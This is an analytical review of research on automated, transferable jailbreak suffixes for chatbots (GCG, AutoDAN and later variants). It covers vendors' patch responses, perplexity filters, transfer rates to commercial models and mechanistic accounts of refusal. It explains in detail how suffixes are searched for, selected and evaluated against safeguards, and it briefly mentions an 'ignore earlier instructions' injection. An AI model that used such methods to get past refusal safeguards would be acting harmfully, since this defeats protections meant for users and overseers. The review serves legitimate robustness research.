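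Metz got responses from the other three companies. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's interim head of policy, said the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and had more work to do. Hannah Wong of OpenAI thanked the researchers and said the company was consistently working to make its models more robust. Elijah Lawal of Google said that Bard already had important guardrails, like those the research proposed, and that Google would keep improving them. None of the three named a specific change or gave a success rate.

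The researchers published some of their suffixes and withheld others to limit misuse. They defended publication by arguing that the method was simple, that similar techniques had already appeared in the literature, and that any determined team would have found it. Because handwritten jailbreaks were widely available, they also thought releasing their own would add little harm in the near term.

Companies could block the published strings. Schneier (2023), in *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, wrote that OpenAI could patch the one in the example but that there were "infinitely more where that came from". On their project page, Zou and colleagues contrasted the automated suffixes with handwritten jailbreaks, which companies could often patch easily.

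This argument holds for models whose weights the attacker has. For closed models, it also depends on a good share of the new suffixes transferring, and the later replications on open models found that many did not. An attacker may be able to generate any number of suffixes and still find only a few that work on a given commercial system.

### The first five months

At least one published string still worked on ChatGPT the day the paper came out. Willison reports in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that he tried it through his software tool, LLM, and got the result the researchers had described.

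The following week, Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could ‘jailbreak’ chatbots like Bard and GPT* reported that many of the specific examples had stopped working, and attributed this to the disclosure. The article doesn't describe a test, so it is unclear which strings had failed, on which chatbots and after how many attempts. Still, the two reports are consistent if the companies began blocking strings only after the strings became public.

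In a December talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper's co-author Zico Kolter (2023) said he didn't think any company had done more than add a rule that matched the exact string printed in the press, probably because so many people were submitting it. He had opened the talk by trying a different string on ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5. It worked on the first attempt, for a request that he said ChatGPT would otherwise always refuse.

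Kolter had warned his audience that the string worked only about half the time, and that GPT-4 was harder to attack. A success rate like this makes individual reports of failure hard to interpret. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the probability of n failures in a row is

0.5ⁿ,

which is 12.5% for three attempts and about 3% for five. Someone who tries a string twice and gets two refusals has therefore learned very little about whether the company has blocked it. A single success is more informative, because it shows that any block was absent or incomplete at that moment.

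Kolter also said that about two months before the talk, his team's attacks had temporarily stopped working on ChatGPT, which would begin to answer, backtrack a little and then decline. He suspected that OpenAI had added a moderation model and later removed it because it interfered with normal use, but he could not confirm this.

His description leaves room for another explanation. A language model can't delete what it has already written, so if text disappeared from the screen, the software around the model must have removed it. If ChatGPT only wrote that it would not continue, retraining the model could explain the change. In either case, a researcher who tested ChatGPT only in October 2023 might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem, but Kolter's demonstration in December suggested that it had not.

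Kolter said Claude 1 had become much harder to attack than when his team first tested it, and he thought Anthropic had applied to it whatever made Claude 2 robust. He gave no success rates, and said the team could still break Claude 1 with some manual work. If he was right, the 2023 result for Claude 1 was out of date within months.

Kolter thought the companies had little reason to do more, since the answers a chatbot could give at the time were not very dangerous and much of the information was already online. He said that in ten years of research on image classifiers, defences had reduced performance so much that nobody wanted to use them. He considered the problem far more serious for systems that process untrusted text or act on a user's behalf.

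### Five causes of a lower success rate

A lower success rate can come from a change to the model, to the system around it or to the test. The table lists five possible causes and an observation that would point to each.

| Cause | Observation |
|---|---|
| The company blocked a published string | The published suffix always fails, but an unpublished suffix from the same kind of search works as often as before |
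| The company added an input filter | The service returns a fixed notice or no answer, whichever version of the model the user selects |
| The company retrained the model | On the same day and through the same interface, the suffix works on the old snapshot but not on the new one |
| The company changed the system prompt | The rate falls in the chat product but stays the same through the programming interface, where the tester controls the system prompt |
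| The researchers changed the test | The earlier suffixes, requests and judge still give the earlier rate on the current system |

These observations are only suggestive, because several causes can produce similar results. For example, a company might train a model on the published strings. The model would then refuse harmful requests that contained them but might still comply with requests that used an unpublished suffix, just as if the company had blocked the strings. Adding a published suffix to a harmless request could help distinguish the two explanations. A rule that matches the string would block this request too, while a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests should still answer it.

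A new system prompt is also easy to confuse with a filter that covers only the chat product, since both lower the attack's success rate there but not through the API. The wording of the replies may help distinguish them, because a filter usually returns the same notice each time, whereas a model with stricter instructions writes refusals that vary with the request.

Kolter's demonstration is a rough version of the test in the table's first row. He believed that the companies had blocked the string published in the press, and he showed that another string still worked. This result would be expected if they had blocked only that exact string, but a single success isn't enough to determine whether the second string worked as often as it had in July.

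Changes in the test are easy to overlook, especially when the earlier figure comes from a news report. Popular Science reported that a suffix that worked on both Vicuna models would transfer 87.9% of the time to GPT-3.5. That figure came from trying up to four suffixes per request, while the better of the two Vicuna suffixes succeeded on 34.3% of requests. A reader who later tried one suffix and measured 34% would think the rate had fallen by more than 50 points, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

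A filter can even raise the measured success rate, because the refusal-phrase rule counts an empty answer as a success. If a filter stopped every attack by returning nothing, the measured success rate would be 100% unless the researchers excluded empty answers.

### How a filter for improbable text works

GCG suffixes are an obvious target for a filter because they often combine tokens that rarely follow one another in normal writing. A second language model can measure how unusual the sequence is.

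For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the filter takes the probability that this second model gives to each token after the ones before it, and computes

average surprise = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

The usual measure, perplexity, is the exponential of this average:

perplexity = exp(average surprise).

A perplexity of 30 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 30 equally likely tokens. If ordinary questions have a perplexity of around 30 and optimised suffixes around 3,000, a filter with a threshold of 500 would let the questions through and stop the suffixes. Its main advantage over a list of blocked strings is that it could stop suffixes that nobody had recorded before.

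Meade and colleagues note that several groups had proposed filtering or preprocessing inputs for this reason. Another group had found that many attacks fail after small changes to individual characters, and proposed making such changes as a defence. Meade and colleagues did not test how any of these defences affect transfer.

The threshold is hard to set because ordinary users also send improbable text, such as code fragments, part numbers, or sentences in a language that was rare in the second model's training data. Lowering the threshold blocks more suffixes but also many of these messages.

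Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million messages contain a suffix, and that the filter stops 99 of these but also 0.5% of the other messages. It would then block about

0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

harmless messages. Fewer than 2% of the blocked messages would be attacks, although the filter caught almost every one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might remove a safeguard that worked, as Kolter suspected OpenAI had done.

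A content filter looks for a harmful subject instead of unusual wording, so it can stop a harmful request that has no suffix. A filter for improbable text would let that request through to the model but might stop a harmless question followed by gibberish. Researchers can test both kinds of input to learn which kind of filter a system uses.

Zou and colleagues doubted that filters would solve the problem because, in their view, every similar detector for image classifiers had failed. Those failures are good reason for caution, but most involved attackers who could study the detector. Someone who uses a finished suffix on a commercial chatbot usually can't, and Kolter agreed that such defences make an attack much harder when the attacker has no access to the system's inner workings.

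### Chat products and programming interfaces

A company's chat website and its API can give different results even when they use the same model. On the website, the company sets the system prompt, how randomly the model picks its words, and which checks run on the text. Through the API, the customer usually sets the system prompt and the randomness, and the company may run fewer or different checks.

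Zou and colleagues suspected a difference of this kind with Claude. In many cases the chat interface produced no answer, apparently because a filter had classified the request as inappropriate before it reached the model. They saw no signs of this filter in the programming interface. From their description, it screened for inappropriate content, not improbable text.

They suggested that the filter might have lowered their success rate on Claude. It could have affected examples that they typed into the website, but it probably doesn't explain the 2.1% for Claude 2 in their table. For the Claude models in that test, the researchers set the parameters that control randomness to zero, which users can normally do only through the programming interface. If the results came through that interface, a filter on the website did not affect them.

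Zou and colleagues thought Anthropic's programming interface had no filter, but they may have been wrong. HarmBench, published in early 2024, noted that the interface did include a filter that users could not turn off, though Anthropic may have added it after the 2023 tests. The low rate for Claude 2 could therefore reflect the model, a filter or both.

This uncertainty matters a great deal for explaining transfer. If a filter stops a suffix before it reaches the model, the failure can't show whether the model would have resisted it. The uncertainty matters less for judging how safe the product was, since users interact with the model and its filters together.

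### Later tests of OpenAI's models

In April 2024, about nine months after the disclosure, Meade and colleagues reported that they had reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They had searched for their own suffixes, so blocking the strings published in 2023 could not have affected the results.

The attack continued to succeed on GPT-3.5, but it is unclear whether this means OpenAI had not fixed the underlying weakness. Meade and colleagues call the model "GPT-3.5-Turbo" without specifying the snapshot. If it dated from before July 2023, its weights could not include any response to the attack, and the result would not be evidence about later training.

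Meade and colleagues argue against relying on closed models because vendors may patch them silently and their filters and instructions are unknown. These problems weaken the evidence from failed attacks more than the evidence from successful ones. A suffix that works has got past every safeguard in place at the time, whereas a failure may be due to any part of the system. Their GPT-3.5 result is therefore good evidence that transfer was possible, but their GPT-4 result is poor evidence that preference optimisation had made that model robust.

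In 2023, the better Vicuna suffix worked about equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only GPT-4 seemed to resist the new suffixes. A different judge or set of requests would probably have lowered both rates, so the contrast suggests that more than the test had changed. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 or its safeguards in the meantime. The similar rates in 2023 may also have been partly a coincidence, since they could have come from two different suffixes.

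Testing whether a company's changes lowered transfer requires running the same suffixes on versions from before and after the disclosure. HarmBench comes close, using one set of suffixes on OpenAI snapshots from June and November 2023. The suffixes raised the success rate less on the later GPT-3.5 than on the earlier one, but more on the later GPT-4. If OpenAI had trained its newer models to resist this kind of suffix, both increases should have been smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the later GPT-4 snapshot was GPT-4 Turbo, a new model rather than an update of the old one.

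The best evidence for a patch is the JailbreakBench retest of June 2024, in which the suffixes succeeded about 5% of the time on OpenAI's models, compared with an earlier 47% on GPT-3.5. The retest used the same suffixes, so the drop is much harder to attribute to a change in the test. But the suffixes were already public by then, so OpenAI could have blocked those particular strings, added a broader filter or changed the model. Testing new suffixes from the same search would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

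Comparisons between the 2023 paper and later studies can't isolate the effect of patching, because the tests changed as well as the models. Repeating the original experiment would be better, but it requires the original models. Zou and colleagues' table lists GPT-3.5 without a date, but they identify it elsewhere in the paper as gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. That model and gpt-4-0314 are both snapshots from March 2023, four months before the disclosure, and HarmBench left them out because their future availability was uncertain. The other three commercial models had undated names, so it isn't clear which versions a repeat would need.

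## Later reports of strong transfer

By mid-2024, published results suggested that suffixes from open models still worked on GPT-3.5 but did little against newer OpenAI models. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported much stronger transfer. Its suffixes came from a single source model, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and succeeded on 90% of test requests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 86% with GPT-4o-mini and 76% with GPT-4o. They also worked on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, with success rates of 54% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's deepseek-reasoner.

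These rates are hard to reconcile with the idea that newer models simply became immune. But each rate is for the best of 50 suffixes, and the search that produced the suffixes started from handwritten text.

### Test design and results

Huang and colleagues modified two existing search methods, GCG and AutoDAN, to also weaken the activity inside the source model that accompanies a refusal. They searched for a suffix separately for each of 50 AdvBench requests, using one source model at a time. They then chose the suffix that succeeded on the most requests and tested it on 50 other randomly selected AdvBench requests. Llama Guard 2 judged the answers.

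A 76% success rate on 50 test requests means 38 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 86%. The interval would be wider if the requests were related.

The table gives the ASR in percent for the best suffix from each search. SCAV is an earlier attack that also builds on AutoDAN.

| Search | Handwritten starting text | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
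| GCG | no | 20 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GCG with the extra aim | no | 86 | 30 | 22 | 22 |
| AutoDAN | yes | 72 | 14 | 56 | 60 |
| SCAV | yes | 72 | 54 | 60 | 70 |
| AutoDAN with the extra aim | yes | 90 | 52 | 76 | 86 |

All seven headline rates come from the last kind of search, which Huang and colleagues call only partially automatic because a person has to write its starting text. The fully automatic version reached 22% on GPT-4o, well above the 2% for plain GCG but far below the headline 76%. The 2023 claim was about strings that a computer found without human help, so 22% is the fairer comparison. The distinction hardly matters on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the fully automatic version reached 86%.

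The results table has no row for plain requests, so the ΔASR is unknown. The baseline was probably low on GPT-4o, since the GCG suffix got only one harmful answer. It may have been higher on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had answered many of HarmBench's requests without a suffix.

Huang and colleagues also tried the same suffixes on HarmBench's 200 standard requests, with two judges.

| Target | AdvBench, Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench, Llama Guard 2 | HarmBench, its own judge |
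|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 90 | 83 | 88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86 | 58 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 44 | 56 |
| o1-mini | 54 | 36 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 32 | 26 |

With the same judge, every rate fell by between 7 and 32 points. AdvBench contains many similar requests, so some of its 50 test requests may have closely resembled the ones used to choose the suffix. The HarmBench rates are therefore a better guide to how well the suffix works on unfamiliar requests. They are still high compared with GCG's rates on GPT-4 in HarmBench's own tests.

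### Choosing one suffix out of 50

An earlier workshop version of the paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, shows how much depends on the choice of suffix. In the abstract, the researchers report that they made 50 plain GCG suffixes on Llama 2, and that the best of them worked on 92% of the requests to that model. Some suffixes in the same set worked on 86% of requests to Mistral, 56% to Vicuna and 50% to GPT-3.5-Turbo. Huang and colleagues note in the full workshop paper that the best suffix was a different one for each target.

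The average suffix was much weaker than the best one. One table in the workshop paper compares the two but gives no unit for the mean, which could be a percentage or a number of requests out of 50. In either case, the average suffix worked on fewer than 3% of requests to Llama 2, while the best worked on 88%. For Vicuna, the average was 9% or 18%, depending on the unit, and the best was 94%.

The later attack shows a similar spread on o1-mini, where its success rate could accurately be reported as about 22%, 54% or 88%. Trying all 50 suffixes on each of 50 requests gives 2,500 attempts, of which 538 succeeded, so a suffix picked at random would have worked on about 22% of requests. The best suffix worked on 54%, and for 88% of requests, at least one of the 50 suffixes worked.

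Choosing the best suffix also accounts for part of the improvement over earlier attacks. Plain AutoDAN suffixes succeeded in 2% of attempts on GPT-4o when each was used only on the request it was made for, while the best single suffix succeeded on 56% of new requests. With the extra aim, these rates were 54% and 76%, so the extra aim improved ordinary suffixes more than the best one.

Huang and colleagues offer several reasons why a suffix made for one request can work better on other requests than the suffixes made for those requests. The search falls far short of the best possible string, and its results vary widely with the random seed, so a large batch will contain some suffixes that work unusually well by chance. Some source requests also produced better suffixes than others over ten repeated runs. Finally, the search usually aims to make the model begin its reply with a fixed affirmative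 phrase, which may be a poor guide to what makes a model comply.

It is less clear which model's answers the researchers used to choose the suffix. Their formula scores each suffix on the target's answers, which would mean sending the target 2,500 prompts before the test. But they also describe an attacker who queries the target only once per request, and a caption attributes all the headline results to "a single best adversarial suffix". If they chose a suffix separately for each target, the seven success rates may come from seven different suffixes. If they instead chose one suffix using Llama 3's answers, it worked on at least about half of the requests to each of these models.

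The best of the 50 plain GCG suffixes from Llama 3 worked on 50% of the selection requests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the GCG suffix in the final test worked on 20% of the new requests. Luck in the selection can't explain the whole drop, because if all 50 suffixes had a true success rate of 20%, the luckiest would work on only about a third of 50 requests. The new requests may have been harder, or the suffix in the final test may have been the best on some other model.

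### Existence and reliability

Three claims in this literature can sound alike but require different evidence. One successful example is enough to show that a transferable suffix exists. Showing that a typical search finds one requires a success rate over many searches, including those that produced nothing useful. Showing that one suffix works on most models requires testing that same suffix on a varied set of targets.

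| Claim | Huang and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A transferable suffix exists for a given target | Good evidence for it on several OpenAI and DeepSeek models | Do not deny it, but found none for Llama 2 |
| A typical search finds one | Evidence against it for the existing searches | Evidence against it for GCG |
| One suffix works on most models | Evidence for it only if the headline rates share one suffix | Evidence against it on 13 open models |

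The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Huang and colleagues write that fewer than 10% of the suffixes made for a single request were universal and transferable, far below the majority of runs that Meade and colleagues require of a reliable method. If one suffix in ten is good, three independent searches have a 27% chance of finding at least one, and 50 have a more than 99% chance. If one in 25 is good, those chances fall to 12% and 87%. With only three searches per source set, Meade and colleagues could easily have missed the kind of suffix that Huang and colleagues looked for. The comparison is loose because Meade and colleagues' searches used 25 requests at once, and the share of good suffixes may differ.

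Too few searches can't fully explain the weak transfer, though. Huang and colleagues made 50 GCG suffixes on each of five open models and tried them on all five. Of the 200 suffixes from other models, the best worked on 4% of requests to Llama 2 and 2% of those to Llama 3. On Vicuna, the best suffix from each of the other models worked on between 80% and 100% of requests. If none of 200 independently made suffixes transfers, the true share that transfer is probably no more than about 1.5%. Huang and colleagues' paper is the one people are most likely to cite against Meade and colleagues, but it gives stronger evidence than theirs that GCG suffixes rarely transfer to Llama 2.

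(Huang and colleagues cite the earlier study as having disproved the claim that GCG "cannot transfer" to a broad range of models. This is the reverse of what it found, and is probably a slip.)

Other work supports the claim that exceptional suffixes exist, at least across requests. Wertheizer and colleagues tested GCG suffixes on 29 requests not used to optimise them. One suffix worked on 27 of the 29, although results differed strongly between models. *SALSA* (2026) warns that suffixes made for individual requests can overfit and transfer poorly, particularly to models whose weights the attacker does not have. This can be true of ordinary suffixes even if exceptional ones exist.

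The claim that one suffix works on most models remains the hardest to settle. Even read favourably, the 2025 results cover commercial models only from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues report no results for Gemini or for Claude, the most resistant target in earlier tests.

### Why failed transfer gives only a lower bound

A transfer test tries a limited set of suffixes, while an attacker may use any string at all. Let r(s) be the true success rate of suffix s on a model, and let S be the set that the researchers tried. Then

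max r(s) over S ≤ max r(s) over all possible suffixes.

Adding suffixes to S can raise the left side but never lower it. So a rate of zero means that the suffixes in S failed, but others might still succeed.

For example, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests when Huang and colleagues ran it directly on Llama 3, and on 58% once they had added the extra aim. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 2% result greatly overstated the model's resistance. Transfer from Llama 3 to Llama 2 showed a similar but smaller increase, from 0% for plain GCG to 8% for the main version of the new attack and 32% for a variant.

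They found the same with a version of Llama 3 given further training, known as Circuit Breaker, to resist jailbreaks. The defence's developers had reported that GCG, with full access to the weights, had a 2.5% success rate on HarmBench. The best suffix transferred from a different model reached 25%, and for 65% of requests at least one of the 50 suffixes worked. That a transferred suffix beat the direct attack suggests the direct search had not found anything close to the best suffix.

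The measured rate can still be too high, because judges make mistakes. Huang and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds because Llama Guard 2 often missed harmful answers, such as fake news stories. But Chao and colleagues found that this judge also raises false alarms. Huang and colleagues corrected some of its verdicts by hand, and the typical errors they list are all missed successes. If they corrected only errors of that kind, the corrections could only have raised their rates.

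On its own, the lower-bound argument is little help in judging risk, because no number of failures can refute the claim that a working suffix exists somewhere. It also matters to an operator how hard it is to find one. If 200 suffixes fail, an attacker who has only those 200 fails too. Average rates like those of Meade and colleagues measure this difficulty, while a best-of-50 rate is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

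### Universal suffixes for decision models

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) used the word "universal" in a setting without refusals or harmful answers. It studied Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that makes decisions instead of writing text. A developer gives Jev a document and a question with fixed answer options, such as whether a news item is about sport, and Jev returns a probability for each option. The attacker can add a short suffix to the document but can't change the question. The attack succeeds if the suffix flips a correct and confident answer, for example from yes to no.

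The researchers found one suffix for each of nine datasets, using ten documents from each, and tested it on documents not used in the search. The suffixes flipped 114 of 264 decisions (43%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 49%), while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

This interval is too narrow to apply to other datasets. It treats the 264 documents as independent observations, but they share nine suffixes, whose rates ranged from 10% to 67%. Using the nine rates as the observations gives an interval of roughly 27% to 60%, assuming the datasets are a random sample of possible ones.

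The claim covers different inputs to a single model, Jev, which was then the only closed commercial model of its type. Liu and colleagues searched for every suffix by querying Jev and tested them all on it. In the terms used for chatbots, they showed partial universality across requests but did not test universality across models.

They did test transfer between tasks. Across 72 pairs of datasets, a suffix from one dataset flipped an average of 18% of the documents in the other. One suffix flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other datasets. As with the jailbreak suffixes, the best result was far above the average. Transfer between tasks is useful to an attacker because many applications can use the same model, but it gives no reason to expect the suffix to work on a different model.

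The study also illustrates the lower bound. Before searching for suffixes, the researchers tried common prompt injections on Jev, such as an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, and none changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. A search that adapted to Jev's answers then succeeded within minutes. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of known attacks measures resistance only to those attacks. They also call their success rates for searches aimed at single documents lower bounds, because the share of flipped documents was still rising when each search ended.

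### Replications and newer models

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication of Huang and colleagues' transfer rates and no test of transferred jailbreak suffixes on leading chat models released in 2026. The high rates on GPT-4o and the reasoning models therefore come from one research group, which used one source model and, for most targets, 50 AdvBench requests.

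Other groups have tested different suffixes on similar targets, mostly with weaker results. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GCG suffixes succeeded on 15.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 17% to GPT-4, and attributes this to weaknesses that different models share. The same attack had succeeded on only 9% of requests to Llama 2, the source model. The higher rates on the GPT models might reflect a shared weakness, but they might also mean that those models would have answered more of the requests without the suffixes.

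*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a suffix made on Vicuna with an improved search. Its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models were higher than those of earlier attacks, but the paper itself describes them as low. The test set included the 25 requests used in the search, which favours the suffix. *SlotGCG* (2026) tested suffixes from Vicuna on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Gemini models, the newest of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and claims that its method transfers at least as well as GCG. GPT-3.5 thus remained a standard target three years after the first experiment, which makes new attacks easy to compare with old ones but provides little evidence about current products.

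The closest test on more recent models, all from 2025, concerns prompt injection. Hofer and colleagues used plain GCG to optimise strings on Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and some for several, and tried them on agents running other models. Both kinds succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 1.9% for single-task strings and 7.7% for multi-task strings. The rates were 24.4% and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family as the source. Plain GCG had also done poorly on GPT-4o in Huang and colleagues' tests. Nobody seems to have tried the stronger 2025 attack on the models Hofer and colleagues targeted.

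## Why a suffix transfers to some models and not others

In the 2023 experiment, suffixes made on Vicuna succeeded on about a third of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to Claude 2. The researchers could only guess why, and their main guess concerned Vicuna's training data. Later studies of open models examined the internal signals that accompany a refusal, the attention a model gives to the suffix, and how similarly two models represent the same text. These studies explain fairly well why some suffixes work on many requests to a single model, but they explain transfer between models much less well.

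### The distillation hypothesis

Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, a form of distillation. Research on image classifiers had found that attacks often transfer much better between a distilled model and its teacher than between models trained independently. The 2023 researchers therefore thought it unsurprising that suffixes fitted to Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5. If they were right, the attack's high success rate on GPT-3.5 was partly due to the choice of source model, and a lower rate on another chatbot was weak evidence of better safety training.

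They had some evidence that the teacher mattered. When they compared source models, suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success rate over a group of black-box targets. But if the hypothesis is right, a student of Claude should produce suffixes that work especially well on Claude. An average over several targets can't show this, because a student of Claude might be a better source model for every target. As a proper test, the researchers proposed training students of Claude, GPT-4 and other chatbots and checking whether the success rate improved.

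The hypothesis also leaves much of the 2023 table unexplained. The Vicuna suffixes did about as well on PaLM 2, where each request got eight chances, as on GPT-3.5, although Vicuna was not trained on PaLM 2's outputs. Adding Guanaco to the source set coincided with a large rise in success on Claude-1, but the researchers did not suggest that Guanaco was trained on Claude's outputs. They allowed that, more generally, language models trained on similar text may share such weaknesses to some extent.

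DistilLlama2-7B, the student of Llama2-7B-Chat in the study by Meade and colleagues, is harder for the hypothesis to explain. If distillation were enough, the student's suffixes should have worked on the teacher, but almost none transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat from the other source models, which apparently included DistilLlama2-7B. Distillation may help an attacker when the teacher is as easy to attack as GPT-3.5 was, but it did not help against the more robust Llama2-7B-Chat.

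### Overfitting to the source models

A suffix can also fit its source models too closely. During the search on the Vicuna and Guanaco models, the 2023 researchers tracked the loss on these sources and the success rate on black-box targets. The loss fell steeply and transfer improved during the first half of the search, but then the loss levelled off and transfer got worse. They took this as a sign of overfitting. The search had probably found most of what the models had in common and begun exploiting details specific to the four sources.

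A lower loss on the source models therefore does not guarantee better transfer. The researchers chose the suffixes with the lowest loss, so those in their table may not have been the most transferable ones they found. However, the evidence for the decline in transfer comes from a single search, and they reported the benefit of stopping earlier only for some cases.

Overfitting may also have weakened Meade and colleagues' suffixes, since their searches ran for many more steps. It was probably not the main reason for their negative results, because their Vicuna and Guanaco suffixes did better on MPT-7B than the 2023 suffixes did. Overfitting alone also cannot explain why the same suffix works on one new model and fails on another, because that difference depends on the model receiving the suffix.

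### Refusal as a direction

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token at every layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Earlier research had found that one direction in this space has a large influence on refusals. Adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. This refusal direction is

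v = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests).

Ball and colleagues used it to define three quantities. Let a be the activation for a request alone and a′ the activation for the same request with a suffix, both measured at the end of the instruction, before the model has written anything. Then

refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

orthogonal shift = ‖(a′ − p(a′)) − (a − p(a))‖,

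where p(a) = (a · v / ‖v‖²) v is the part of a that lies along the refusal direction. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request by itself activates refusal. The push measures how much the suffix reduces that signal, and the orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions.

Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that the refusal direction is (1, 0) and that adding a suffix changes the activation from (3, 1) to (0.5, 2). The request's refusal connectivity is 3, the component of its original activation along the refusal direction. The suffix lowers this component to 0.5, so the push is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Removing this component leaves (0, 1) without the suffix and (0, 2) with it, so the orthogonal shift is 1.

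The size of the push depends on the length of the refusal direction v. If v were (2, 0), the same change would give a push of 5 and still an orthogonal shift of 1. Raw pushes from different models are therefore not comparable, and Ball and colleagues rescaled each quantity by its standard deviation before using it.

### How well the three quantities explain success

The study used four open models: Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, the researchers ran 100 searches that differed only in their random seed, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then paired every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A research assistant checked 2,000 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98.65% of them.

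Suffixes transferred between requests most successfully on Qwen and least successfully on Llama 3.2, with Vicuna and Llama 2 in between. Preference optimisation alone doesn't explain this order, because Qwen had gone through it and Vicuna had not.

Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to relate the three quantities to the odds of success. A coefficient of β means that an increase of one standard deviation in a quantity multiplies the odds by e^β. The regression also allowed for some requests being easier, and some suffixes stronger, for reasons the three quantities don't capture. The table gives the coefficients with all three quantities included. "n.s." means not statistically significant, and the last row gives the share of variation that the measured quantities account for.

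| Quantity | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen | Qwen suffixes on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% | 4% |

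The push had a large effect on three of the four models. On Qwen, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 21. For an otherwise average pair, this raises the probability of success from 2.9% to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same relative increase multiplied the odds by 2.9, which raises the probability only from 0.14% to 0.41%.

Refusal connectivity had the largest effect on Vicuna. On Qwen and Llama 2 it had no significant effect by itself, but a clearly negative one in the regression that included the push. This is probably because a given push leaves more of the refusal signal when connectivity is higher. For example, a push of 2.5 leaves a signal of 0.5 if the request starts at 3, and 2.5 if it starts at 5.

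The orthogonal shift is harder to interpret. Considered alone, it was associated with greater success on all four models, strongly on Llama 2 (2.54). In the joint regression, its effect was small and changed sign on Vicuna and Llama 2. Suffixes that change the activation a lot may change it in every direction, which would make the orthogonal shift partly a proxy for the push.

### Similar requests and unequal models

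Ball and colleagues found little sign that a suffix made for one request, such as a request about hacking, works best on similar requests. They measured similarity in two ways, with the model's own activations and with a separate program that compares the meaning of sentences. Greater similarity went with more transfer on every model, but it explained at most 4.8% of the variation in transfer, and almost none on Vicuna. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a suffix made for one request can work better on others. The result may not hold for near-duplicates, which are probably rare among JailbreakBench's 100 requests.

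Suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen much better than Qwen's transferred to Llama 3.2. On Qwen, the push and the refusal connectivity affected the success of Llama 3.2's suffixes in the same direction as they did for Qwen's own. Qwen's suffixes succeeded so rarely on Llama 3.2 that the regression showed no significant effects.

The similarity between Llama 3.2 and Qwen can't alone explain this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions. The simplest explanation is that Qwen is easier to attack with any suffix. The source model may matter too, if a search has to find a stronger suffix to succeed against a robust model. Results from one pair of models can't separate these explanations.

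### Changing the push and the request

The regressions show that successful suffixes push activations away from refusal, but they do not establish that this push causes the success. Ball and colleagues ran two kinds of intervention to test whether it does.

In one experiment, researchers reworded the requests and compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in success rate. As expected, wordings with higher connectivity were harder to jailbreak, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Squaring these correlations shows that connectivity explains about 0.6% and 3% of the variation. Rewording a request also changes other things, such as whether it sounds hypothetical, so even this small effect may not come from connectivity.

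In the other experiment, they altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push or a larger orthogonal shift, and tested the new suffixes on 20 requests. At best, favouring the push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and favouring the orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. Weighting either too heavily made the suffixes worse than those from the original search.

The gains support a causal role for the push, but they are small in absolute terms, and each is the best of six variants. The result for the orthogonal shift is particularly fragile. The 100 suffixes produced 53 successes instead of 29, and each suffix could succeed up to 20 times, so two exceptional suffixes could account for the whole difference.

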